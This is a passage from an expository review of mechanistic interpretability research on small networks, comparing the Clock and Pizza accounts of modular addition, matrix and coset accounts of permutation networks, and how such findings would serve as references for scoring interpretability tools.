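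The universality hypothesis is the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar mechanisms. Modular addition seemed to support it, since Nanda and colleagues found the Clock in all five of their networks, with only the frequencies differing. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with small differences in design, and some seemed to add in another way.

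### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply waves in a by waves in b. Attention heads can do this because they multiply the values they copy by attention weights, which also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability from one network by fixing its attention weights so that every head attended equally to both numbers. The network still learned to add modulo 59. They named its algorithm the Pizza because it uses points inside the circle, where the toppings would be, instead of on the rim.

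On a 12-hour clock face, the Pizza computes 8 + 6 as follows.

1. It places both numbers on the circle, as the Clock does. 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.
2. It takes the average of the two points, (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is inside the circle in the direction of 210°.
3. It doubles the angle of the midpoint. Twice 210° is 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.
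4. It scores each candidate answer by how well the candidate's angle matches the doubled one.

The doubling is needed because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints in opposite directions. The midpoint for 8 + 6 is towards 7 o'clock, but the midpoint for 2 + 0 is towards 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line between these two directions, and doubling the angle makes both ends of the line point to 2 o'clock. Pairs that add up to 3 have their own line, turned by 15°. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, or equivalently, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

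Doubling an angle would normally require multiplication too, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, and these networks can easily compute absolute values. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the outputs of two neurons that receive x and −x add up to |x|. For 8 + 6, this method gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 for the cosine of the doubled angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61 for the sine. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at 63°, and the nearest hour is 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more complicated combination of such terms.

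### The extra factor

A midpoint can be near the rim or near the centre, and this affects the network's outputs. Let x = wa and y = wb be the angles of the two numbers. Two more identities from school trigonometry apply:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

Halving both sums gives the midpoint. It is the point on the rim at angle (x + y)/2, multiplied by cos((x − y)/2), so its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Step 3 doubles the angle and roughly preserves this distance. The logit for a candidate c is therefore approximately

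|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock's logit is the Pizza's logit without the first factor. For the right answer, c equals a + b, so the second factor is 1. The Clock's logit is therefore always 1, while the Pizza's depends on how far apart a and b are.

| Sum | Angle between the two numbers | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
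| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre is on every line, so all twelve candidates score 0. The midpoints for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also at the centre, so a single Pizza can't distinguish these sums even though their answers differ.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. The network compensates by running several Pizzas at different frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the network's largest circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. A network with ordinary attention answered every sum correctly with three circles.

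### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor and the Pizza's equal treatment of its two inputs to compare the network with fixed attention to the one with ordinary attention.

Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the same change to either has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, and vice versa, so the two responses generally differ. The measure is the average similarity of the responses, with a maximum of 100%.

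Their other measure, distance irrelevance, is calculated from the logits of correct answers. It is the spread of these logits among sums with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all sums. It is 0 if the difference completely determines the logit and near 1 if the difference hardly affects it.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
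| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Both results fit the Pizza algorithm for the first network and the Clock algorithm for the second. Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of the first network's three main circles and compared all the resulting logits with both formulas. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have attributed the remaining quarter to noise, even though the network runs the Pizza algorithm.

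To see what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that blended ordinary attention weights with fixed ones. They varied the blend using an attention rate, from 0 for completely fixed to 1 for completely ordinary. Low rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates mostly Clocks, with a fairly clear boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention rate. The researchers suggest that extra width improves the rest of the network more than it improves attention.

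This pattern led them to try a very wide network with completely ordinary attention. After several attempts, they got one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.16, which makes it a Pizza by their criteria. Ordinary attention therefore doesn't guarantee that a network runs the Clock. They also think some networks may be hybrids, with the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In one network that ended up with the Clock, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early in training and then faded.

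Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers, had embeddings that met their standard for being circular. Some of the others had embeddings that looked like a line or a looping curve when plotted. Later work suggested that the looping curves appear when a plot combines two directions that belong to different frequencies, even though each frequency has its own circle. That may not explain all the exceptions, because Zhong and colleagues' standard measures how closely each direction follows a single wave, whatever it is plotted against.

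### A common algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

By the exact Chinese remainder theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can therefore add their remainders, which gives 2 + 0 = 2 modulo 3 and 0 + 2 = 2 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both of these remainders is 2, so 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12. The same method works for any modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1.

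Waves can represent remainders. A clock hand that moves 120° per hour points in the same direction at 2, 5, 8 and 11, the hours that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Mathematicians call such a set of evenly spaced numbers a coset. A hand that moves 90° per hour points in the same direction at 2, 6 and 10, which form a coset for division by 4. Only 2 belongs to both sets, so if a network adds the scores from both hands, 2 scores highest.

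59 and 113 are prime, so they have no factors other than 1 and themselves, but a wave still groups numbers together, though less sharply. One of the frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' published Pizza network is 15. Modulo 59, a hand with this frequency is almost back where it started after four steps, because 4 × 15 = 60, one more than 59. A neuron that responds to 0 with a strength of 1 therefore responds to 4 and 55 with 0.99 and to 8 and 51 with 0.98, but hardly at all to 1. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this, whose members are a few steps of 4 apart, an approximate coset.

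In their account, a network uses a small number of frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets, and a neuron is active when its approximate coset contains the answer. The output layer adds up the neurons' outputs. Many wrong answers share an approximate coset with the right one at a particular frequency, but few do so at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it chooses m frequencies at random, and each contributes equally to the logits. The right answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

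m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. For even odds (ρ = 0.5) and a margin of about 16% of the maximum score (δ = 0.156), this simplifies to m > ln n. That is 4.1 frequencies for a modulus of 59, 4.7 for 113 and 8.5 for 4,999. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies for 113, which is about right. The derivation uses some rough approximations, though, and McCracken and colleagues say that it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks.

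Their experiments support logarithmic growth better than they support the exact numbers. They trained Clock and Pizza transformers, as well as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have blocks of neurons but no attention, on moduli from single digits to several thousand. In all three, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. The one exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency, about n/2 for modulus n. Adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, but the researchers don't know why.

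McCracken and colleagues also found that, in the first layer of all these networks, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. They call such neurons simple neurons. Relabelling the numbers so that each neuron's frequency becomes 1 makes neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and an MLP look alike. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

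The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser than the name suggests. For a modulus of 66, all the architectures learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies. For 91, which is 7 × 13, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs from 100,000 random starting points and found every frequency about equally often, with no bias toward those related to the factors, just as they did for the prime number 89. This result led them to the idea of approximate cosets.

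The common algorithm does not specify the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. In both, the network was already known to use a few frequencies and add up a cosine for each, but the two differ in how it combines a and b before that. McCracken and colleagues accept this. They compare the networks to programs that use the same search procedure but can store their data in different ways, and they say that networks can share an algorithm as a whole even when their circuits differ.

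### The same shape inside both networks

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza networks also combine a and b in the same way.

They studied the values that the first layer of neurons receives. At a single frequency, the values for all pairs of inputs form a shape, which should differ between the two algorithms. In a Clock, attention has already added the angles, so the values should form a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In a Pizza, they should form a filled disc, because the midpoints are spread over the inside of the circle.

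Simple neurons cannot produce the circle. A simple neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ determine which inputs it responds to most. This is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and no weighted sum of such terms is a wave in a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that only two shapes are possible if the phases for a and b follow the same distribution. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the values form the Pizza's disc. Otherwise they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with a and b represented by positions on two separate circles.

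The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as their examples of a Pizza and a Clock. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance at the frequency they examined, and the points formed a disc. The points also formed a disc in an MLP that received the sum of the two embeddings. They formed a torus, with the variance spread evenly over four directions, only in an MLP that received the embeddings side by side.

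To check that these weren't unusual cases, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four kinds and recorded which pair of inputs, a and b, activated each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, that pair has a = b. In the networks with fixed and ordinary attention, most neurons were on or near the line a = b. A statistic that is 0 for identical distributions was 0.03 between the two kinds of attention, but at least 0.17 between the side-by-side MLP and any of the others. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

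They regard the disc and the torus as the same solution because the disc is a projection of the torus. That is reasonable if the question is whether networks share a family of shapes, but a tool that counts the dimensions a network uses should report two for the disc and four for the torus.

Some of the evidence fits their conclusion less well. Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient symmetricity of 33% on the published Clock network, but it would be 100% if the neurons received only the sum of the two embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also infer from the neurons' activity that this network's logits should depend on a − b, but its distance irrelevance of 0.85 suggests only a weak dependence. When they calculated gradient symmetricity for their own networks, the same statistic came to 0.78 between the two kinds of attention, which is a large difference. Neither of the older measures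 always distinguishes the two kinds, but ordinary attention evidently does something that fixed attention does not.

Part of the explanation may be that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in a + b, as the Clock predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linear layer, which isn't strong enough to give every neuron such a wave. These networks could therefore be mostly Pizza with a little Clock.

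They also didn't re-analyse the network in which Nanda and colleagues first found the Clock, and the published measurements of that network don't look like a plain Pizza. A single wave in a + b explained at least 93% of the variance along each of the network's ten directions. In an ideal Pizza, the extra factor would limit this to 8/π², or about 81%. This doesn't directly contradict the disc, because Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' outputs and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured their inputs. But the higher figure is a reason not to assume that Nanda and colleagues' network works like the two published by Zhong and colleagues.

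### What happens to a tool scored against the Clock

Someone might test an interpretability tool on a modular addition network using the Clock algorithm as the correct answer when the network actually runs something closer to the Pizza algorithm. How much this mistake matters depends on what the tool reports.

Evaluating a tool that looks for meaningful directions mostly doesn't depend on which of the two algorithms a network learned, because both place the numbers on circles at a few frequencies and end up with waves in a + b at those frequencies. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* compared its directions with Fourier features, and that comparison would still be valid under either algorithm.

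A tool that proposes a whole algorithm could propose the Clock for a Pizza network and still pass the usual tests, because they may not distinguish the two. When an interchange intervention inserts the values from 50 + 20 into the run on 3 + 4, a Pizza should usually output 70, just as a Clock should, because its values along the relevant directions are the same waves, shrunk by a factor that depends on 50 − 20. The ablations have a similar weakness. Keeping only the waves in a + b improved Nanda and colleagues' network, but it would probably improve a Pizza too, since it removes the unwanted factor.

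Assuming the wrong algorithm most affects the evaluation of tools that select components. In a Clock network, the attention pattern is part of the calculation because the heads multiply by weights that vary with the input. In the Pizza network with fixed attention, the pattern is constant and the heads only copy. If a tool reported that a network's attention pattern could be held constant without hurting performance, the finding would be wrong if judged against the Clock algorithm but correct if judged against the Pizza algorithm.

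### Agreement at one level and not at another

McCracken and colleagues' common algorithm holds whichever of the two algorithms a network runs, but it leaves out most of what these tools report, which limits its use as a reference. It doesn't determine which frequencies a network will use, because these change with the random starting weights. It doesn't specify which neurons belong to each frequency, and McCracken and colleagues leave open how many neurons a frequency needs. It gives attention heads no particular role, since it also describes MLPs, which have no attention heads.

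| Level of description | Do networks trained on modular addition agree? | What a reference at this level could score |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | Yes, if they are accurate | Predictions of behaviour |
| A few frequencies, with one cosine added for each | Yes, nearly always | Claims about the overall strategy |
| Shape of the values that neurons receive | Disc in three of the four architectures, torus in one | Claims about dimensions and geometry |
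| How the network combines a and b | Disputed | Clock or Pizza as an explanation |
| Which frequencies | No | Directions |
| Which heads, neurons and edges | No | Circuits |

For this task, the unique answer that the critics of ground truth asked for seems to exist only towards the top of the table, while most automated tools produce answers that belong in the bottom two rows. For those tools, the common algorithm only makes it easier to work out a reference for each network. For example, someone who knows that a network has a handful of frequencies can find them with a Fourier transform and group the neurons by frequency.

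Two tools that report different frequencies, such as 14 and 35 versus 17 and 3, may both be right if they describe different networks, but they contradict each other if they describe the same one. Tools that output "Clock" and "adds up cosines at a few frequencies" may agree even on the same network, since the second phrase may be a less specific description of the same algorithm.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

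In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a test for whether the results of reverse-engineering one network apply to another, so that researchers don't have to repeat all the work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they use a sample.

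1. Find components of the first network that make no difference to its behaviour on the task, and alter them. The altered network should still run the same algorithm. Do the same for the second network.
2. Measure how different two networks are by how badly a linear function converts the internal values of one into those of the other.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own altered version than to the other network, and repeat with new alterations.

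Sun and Toneva call the test's score congruity. If both networks run the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own altered version than to the other's only about half the time, which gives a congruity near 1. If each network is always closer to its own, congruity is 0.

The researchers first tried the test on a case where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count or compare its elements. They then trained 100 networks of varying sizes to follow each program, using the method behind InterpBench. Networks that followed the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between networks that followed different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those that followed sorting programs and those that followed counting programs. The test therefore detected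 partial similarity between algorithms that share a step, which a yes-or-no comparison would have missed.

Sun and Toneva also applied the test to indirect object identification in language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The results matched those findings, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

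The test has no built-in level of description, so the user has to set one. Sun and Toneva proved that without a fixed level, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. For example, a Clock and a Pizza are identical if each is described as a single step that takes the input and returns the output. Conversely, a network could run a Clock and a Pizza side by side and average their results, and both algorithms would then be correct abstractions of it.

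In practice, the alterations in step 1 set the level. Modular addition is a useful example, although Sun and Toneva did not test it. Holding the attention pattern constant leaves a Pizza intact but disrupts a Clock. By allowing or ruling out this alteration in both networks, a researcher decides whether to treat the attention pattern as an implementation detail or as part of the algorithm. Researchers also usually need patching or similar methods to identify the unimportant components before they can choose the alterations.

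A high score indicates that two networks share an algorithm but doesn't identify it, so someone still has to reverse-engineer at least one of them. The score also doesn't show that the networks use the same components. Earlier work on the Pythia models found that the larger ones use more components for indirect object identification, even though the interpretation stays the same. A researcher could use the test to justify applying an account of the steps in a small Pythia model to a large one, but would still have to search the large model for the heads that carry out those steps.

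## Whether the published mechanisms are correct and complete

Researchers can apply an account of one network to others only if the account is correct. Later work has corrected or extended several well-known accounts, including some of networks small enough to run on every possible input.

### Two accounts of one network

A permutation of five cards in a row is a rule for rearranging them, such as "swap places 1 and 2". There are 120 such rules. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The product depends on the order. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the first card to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it only to place 2.

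*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies a small network trained to take two permutations, a and b, and output their product ab. The network looks up a list of numbers for each input, passes both lists through one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers. A representation assigns a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, to every permutation, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. There are several such representations. The paper concludes that the network uses them to compute ab by matrix multiplication, in three steps.

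1. It looks up the matrices for a and b.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix of the permutation that undoes c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels ab exactly, and the sum is as large as it can be.

The Clock is a special case. Its matrices are rotations, and the diagonal sum for c is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

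The network they studied most closely used two representations. The sign representation assigns each permutation 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its diagonal sum is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4. No wrong answer scores more than 2, because two different permutations can agree on at most three cards.

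In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it amounts to multiplying two numbers. In their account, the neurons test simple facts about the product, such as whether the card from place 5 ends up in place 1.

The 24 permutations that leave the card in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, because the product of any two of them also leaves it there. The 24 that move this card to place 2 form a coset of the subgroup, and so do the 24 that move it to place 3. A neuron can detect whether the card from place 5 ends up in place 1 using only which coset each input belongs to. The card ends up there if the place where the first permutation puts it is the same as the place from which the second permutation moves a card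 to place 1.

In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first permutation for places 1 to 5, respectively, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when the places match.

| First permutation moves the card from 5 to | Second permutation fills place 1 from | Sum | Neuron's output | Output of a neuron with opposite signs | Card in place 1? |
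|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | −2 + 4 = 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 | 4 | No |

The neuron with opposite signs is needed because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative sum. If either neuron is active, the card is not in place 1, and the output weights favour the answers that put it somewhere else. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of card and place, are enough to identify the product. Some neurons in the trained networks use other subgroups, such as the even permutations.

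### Why the same evidence fitted both

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence, similar to the evidence for the Clock. The diagonal sums of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Almost all the variance in the input weights lay in directions that correspond to entries of the same matrices. The researchers could reconstruct the standard matrix of ab almost perfectly from the neurons' values. When they removed the directions that carry this matrix, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups (sets with a product of this kind).

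The coset account also predicts nearly all of this. Stander and colleagues say that the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share. For cosets defined by one card and one place, that count is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place. This number is the diagonal sum plus 1, so the two accounts rank the answers identically.

The weights don't distinguish between the two accounts either. Any quantity that depends only on where one card goes is a constant plus a combination of entries of the standard matrices, so neurons that track cards would also have weights in the directions that Chughtai and colleagues found. Reconstructing the matrix of ab from the neurons' values shows that they contain information about it, but not that the network got this information by multiplying two matrices. The part that corresponds to the matrix of ab makes up only 11.3% of the variance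 in the neurons associated with the standard representation. The ablation doesn't distinguish between the accounts because it removes the information under both.

To support their coset account, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five elements and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they found the subgroup whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's input, then compared the input's variation within those cosets with its total variation. More than 99.2% of neurons had less variation within cosets than overall, and for the vast majority it was less than a millionth of the total. In 126 of the 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit left the accuracy unchanged. The matrix account gives no reason to expect a neuron's input to take only a handful of distinct values.

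### Causal tests that did not decide the matter

Stander and colleagues also tested predictions of the coset account by intervening on the networks. For example, the two inputs must be able to cancel, so reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should not hurt it. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative sums. All the predictions held, and they argued that the matrix account doesn't predict the last one.

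Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same tests on networks that add modulo 53. This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues. Because 53 is prime, the integers modulo 53 have only trivial subgroups under addition, so these networks cannot be using exact cosets.

| Intervention | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
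|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
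| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Each intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. The result for the absolute value has a simple explanation that doesn't involve cosets. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel when the network sums its neurons. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| therefore roughly doubles the remaining signal, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

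The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because a network that uses a different algorithm also passes. McCracken and colleagues might reply that a prime modulus still has approximate cosets. If that is right, the control rules out less than it seems to, but the tests still can't show that the cosets are exact.

### What both accounts had missed

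Wu and colleagues found structure that connects the two accounts. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card. Multiplying these vectors by a permutation's matrix rearranges them in the same way that the permutation rearranges the cards. The network's weights are built from these vectors.

Let x and y be the inputs, z a candidate answer, ρ(x) the matrix for x, and a a fixed vector that the network learns. The score of z is, up to scale,

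−Σ (u · ρ(z)v) × ReLU(u · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)v),

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs (u, v) of the five vectors. The ReLU is a neuron's output, and the factor in front of it is the weight from that neuron to z. Since the matrices only permute the vectors, u · ρ(x)a can take just five values. In the card example, those are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neurons therefore look constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, and their weights are also combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed.

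Because the sum includes every pair, permuting the vectors only changes the order of its terms. Wu and colleagues use this to rewrite the score as

−Σ (u · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v) × ReLU(a · (u − v)),

where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every card in place, and the factor in front is just u · v. This is largest when u and v are the same vector, and those pairs add nothing to the score, because u − v is then zero and so is the ReLU. For a wrong answer, some of the large factors fall on pairs for which the ReLU is positive, and the minus sign turns them into penalties.

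This also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation permutes has ten members, so a network would need at least 100 neurons for it, instead of 25 for the standard one.

A tool that returned cosets would have lost points against the 2023 account by Chughtai and colleagues, as would one that returned matrices against the first 2024 account, by Stander and colleagues. Both accounts were right about the individual neurons, but neither explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues left open how the ReLUs multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not specify the weights closely enough to guarantee correct answers, since many sets of weights cancel when they should but still produce wrong answers.

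### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is, an approach from 2024 work by Gross and colleagues. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation.

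1. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation of them. From the explanation, it builds an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

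Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a lead of 10 points, and the difference between the networks can reduce this lead by at most 6. The real network's lead is then at least 4. If the difference could reduce the lead by as much as 12, the program would prove nothing about that pair, even if the real network gets it right. A bad explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the idealised network against the real weights.

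With the new explanation, the second step takes very little compute. The idealised network's scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs and one run is enough to find it.

| Basis for the proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Permuted vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

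These are averages over 100 networks. The 50.4% average is misleading because the program proved an accuracy near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. It proved at least 95% for 45 networks. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found many networks that depart from their explanation. In some, the vector a differs from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution. Others lacked some of the 25 pairs. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the program proved an average accuracy of 91.7%.

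The attempted proofs revealed that about half of the 100 networks work differently. The properties that the two earlier studies reported would not have revealed this, because all 100 networks have them. Anyone who wants to use networks like these as a reference could run the program on each one and keep those with a high guarantee.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, since an idealised network built from a wrong explanation would be unlikely to match the real network so closely. But a different explanation, perhaps at another level of description, could give an equally good guarantee. A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains real observations, and that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in their proof wherever the account left details unspecified. They also had to translate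 an informal explanation into a program, and someone else might translate it better.

The method has so far saved about a second and a half on a problem that a computer can solve by trying every case. Trying every case is impossible for a language model, so a proof would be far more useful there, but it would require a far more complete explanation of the model than anyone has.

### The unexplained step in the Pizza

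The account of the Pizza algorithm also left one step unexplained. In that account, the network averages two points on a circle, and the block of neurons then doubles the angle of the midpoint. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling only by listing the block's outputs for every input, which shows that the neurons double the angle but not how they do it.

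Yip and colleagues trained networks with fixed attention to add modulo 59. They found that each neuron has a phase φ, which determines the midpoint angle it responds to most. The neuron's output weights form a wave over the candidate answers, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. At each frequency, the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

These two facts explain the doubling. Let s be the angle of the midpoint and t the angle of candidate c. Leaving aside the length of the midpoint, a neuron contributes ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) to the score of c. If there were infinitely many neurons with every possible phase, their sum would be an integral, and this integral has an exact value:

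∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t), with φ running from −π to π.

The result is largest when t equals 2s, the doubled angle. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum, like estimating the area under a curve with one rectangle per neuron. With only four neurons, at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the sum is (|cos s| − |sin s|) cos t, which contains the rough formula for doubling an angle from the previous section. The trained network has 512 neurons for four frequencies, and its sum is much closer to the integral.

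Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that the sum differs from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Their explanation also let them prove an upper bound on the error without trying every input, but that bound was much looser, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap between the bound and the measured error to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

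The Pizza formula fitted the network's output scores less well than the Clock formula did, even though a network with fixed attention can't use attention to multiply. Splitting each ReLU into its two terms, x/2 and |x|/2, explained the poorer fit.

| Formula | Variance explained in the full scores | Variance explained in the part due to \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 86% | 99% |
| Clock | 98% | 85% |

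The neurons do implement the Pizza algorithm, but most of them also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is the main frequency. The Pizza fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where k(a − b) is 180°. There, −cos(k(a − b)) is 1, so the extra term supports the right answer most strongly. The published account describes the algorithm's weakness but omits the second wave, which compensates for it.

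A researcher who classified this network by its output scores would call it a Clock. Zhong and colleagues may have missed the effect because they isolated one circle at a time, which would remove the wave at twice the frequency. A similar effect could be present in the published Clock network whose neurons' inputs formed a Pizza-like disc, although Yip and colleagues studied only networks with fixed attention.

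Of the 151 networks checked, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output of every neuron, as the explanation requires. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were also close to twice the input phases at every frequency. The explanation fits many networks trained this way, but a tester would have to confirm that it holds for the one in use.

### A test network that did something else

The published accounts of permutations and of the Pizza algorithm were partly right. In another case, a network apparently lacked the mechanism that had made it worth using as a test.

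Braun and colleagues introduced the network in 2025 to test parameter decomposition, a family of methods that try to split a network's weights into parts that each do a separate job. The network has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at a time, using only 50 neurons. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. It therefore seemed to be computing in superposition, with many functions sharing the same neurons, as researchers suspect language models do.

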